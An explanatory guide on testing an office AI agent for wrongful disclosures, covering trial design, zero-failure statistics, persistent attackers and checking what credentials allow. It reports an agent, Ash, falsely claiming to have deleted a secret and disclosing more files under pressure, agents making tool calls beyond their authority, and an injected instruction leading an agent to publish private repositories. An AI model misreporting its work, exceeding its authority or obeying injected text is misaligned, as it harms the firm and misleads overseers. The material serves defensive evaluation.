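The firm should run the tests on a copy of its systems, using invented files that contain distinctive names and figures. Testers can then search outgoing messages for those details. They should also check the mailbox and file server themselves, since an agent's own account may be wrong. One agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted a secret when the email containing the secret was still in the online mailbox.

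Searching for exact text isn't enough to catch every disclosure, because an agent can disclose a figure in other words. In a sample of 192 trials that people also examined, Chen and colleagues' fixed rules found only a third of the privacy violations. The rules and a language model judge together found them all, with a few false alarms.

An agent can also get the right result through an unauthorised step. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that several people share, counts each tool call made under the wrong person's identity or beyond the speaker's authority. It reports such calls in 22 to 72 per cent of sessions, depending on the agent. Counting only properly authorised successes lowered the agents' scores by 11 to 24 percentage points. At Harbour, the agent might fetch the right floor plan for the lighting designer but wrongly use the director's account to do it.

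### How much 300 clean trials prove

The 240 combinations can expose weaknesses, but because the director chose them, they can't show how often the agent would fail in daily work. To estimate that, testers need requests that resemble those the agent will receive, in roughly the same proportions. Old emails to the firm are a good source.

Suppose the agent handles 300 such requests, all of which it should refuse, and wrongly serves none. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

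*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that makes no wrongful disclosures in 300 trials could still fail about 1 per cent of the time. This is a quick estimate, found by dividing 3 by the number of trials when none of them fails. At that rate, 1,000 such requests a month would lead to about ten wrongful disclosures.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate, with 1,000 requests |
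|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

GPT-5.2 had no failures in 544 scenarios, so by the same calculation its true failure rate could be up to about 0.55 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The Harbour firm handles far fewer requests. If 20 a month should be refused, a 1 per cent failure rate would cause one wrongful disclosure about every five months. That may be acceptable for floor plans but not for the cost estimate, so the firm should count test results for sensitive files separately. If only 30 of the 300 trials involved the estimate and none failed, the failure rate for that file could still be up to about 10 per cent.

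The trials must also differ from one another. Sending ten requests thirty times each, with small changes in wording, provides much less evidence than sending 300 different requests, because an agent that handles one version of a request correctly will probably handle the others too.

Estimating the rate of wrongful refusals requires a separate sample of people whom the agent should serve. If the agent turned away 15 of 300, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 per cent. The firm might accept that rate if the people refused could easily reach the project lead.

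### Why determined strangers do more damage

A random sample measures how the agent treats people who ask once and accept the answer. Somebody who wants the cost estimate will try again. If each new attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, which can increase the risk. Suppose the agent fails on 1 per cent of requests because it always fails on one kind, such as a forwarded message with the director's signature. A random sample would still show a failure rate of about 1 per cent, but a stranger who discovered the weakness could use it every time and tell others about it. The stranger also chooses what to ask for, so the failures would involve the most valuable files.

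An agent can also give in to repeated pressure within one conversation. After Ash published the names of several researchers, one of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory, disclosed more of its files and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its whole memory file. Chen and colleagues also found that some early refusals weakened after repeated requests.

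Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, extended CIMemories, a 2025 test of which personal details an assistant should share, to conversations between two agents. Even without hostile pressure, disclosure rose by up to three times when the conversation lengthened from one turn to six. They tested only Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, so the size of the increase may differ in other models.

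The firm therefore needs a different test for determined strangers. It could give five people an afternoon each to obtain the cost estimate, letting them open new accounts, change channels and build on earlier answers. It would then report how many succeeded and how long they took. If all five failed, that would be encouraging, but five people are too few to show that the agent rarely fails. Limiting the number of attempts would also help, as would carrying refusals over from one channel to another, since Ash lost track of its earlier suspicion when the researcher opened a new channel.

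### What the credentials would still allow

Even a long and varied test records only what the agent did. The agent may have behaved well because nobody found the request that would mislead it. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend examining both the agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects it is still able to cause.

In their proposal for permission budgets, Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, directly or through the credentials and tool servers it can reach. In their example, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. With a common type of broad access token, it has about 40 tools that work in every repository its user can access, and 16 of them can make changes.

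The assistant's token would let it read private repositories and publish their contents, even if it had written perfect summaries a thousand times in testing. A malicious instruction in a public repository has reportedly caused an agent to do this. A token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented it, whatever the model did.

A tester looks for effects that the controls allow but the policy doesn't permit. To find them, the tester can write a short program that uses the agent's credentials to attempt each forbidden act on the copied systems. The program doesn't use a language model, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone can persuade the agent.

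For Harbour, the combined results might look like this:

| Forbidden act | Times the agent did it in 300 trials | Do the credentials allow it? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the estimate with the lighting designer through the file server | 0 | No, the server checks the recipient | Nothing |
| Email the estimate to the client's lawyer | 0 | Yes, the mail account accepts any attachment and address | Check outgoing mail before it leaves |
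| Upload the minutes to a service without a contract | 0 | Yes, the agent can reach any website | Limit uploads to services in the register |
| Pay the supplier's new bank account before the director approves it | 0 | No, the payment program holds the payment | Nothing |

The agent behaved equally well in all four rows, but in two of them the firm depends entirely on it continuing to do so.

The firm should close any gap that would let the agent do serious and permanent harm, even if the agent has never used it. For minor acts, a list of what the agent could do can exaggerate the danger, because it treats unlikely acts the same as likely ones. Nobody could list every combination of tools either. Employees also have access to many things they never misuse, but unlike the agent, they have jobs to lose.

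The list can't replace the trials either. The credentials have to let the agent send floor plans to people on the project, and only a trial can show whether it picks the right plan or adds a remark about the firm's margins. The firm should repeat the trials whenever the model or its harness changes, and update the list when somebody changes a credential, a tool or a server's rules.
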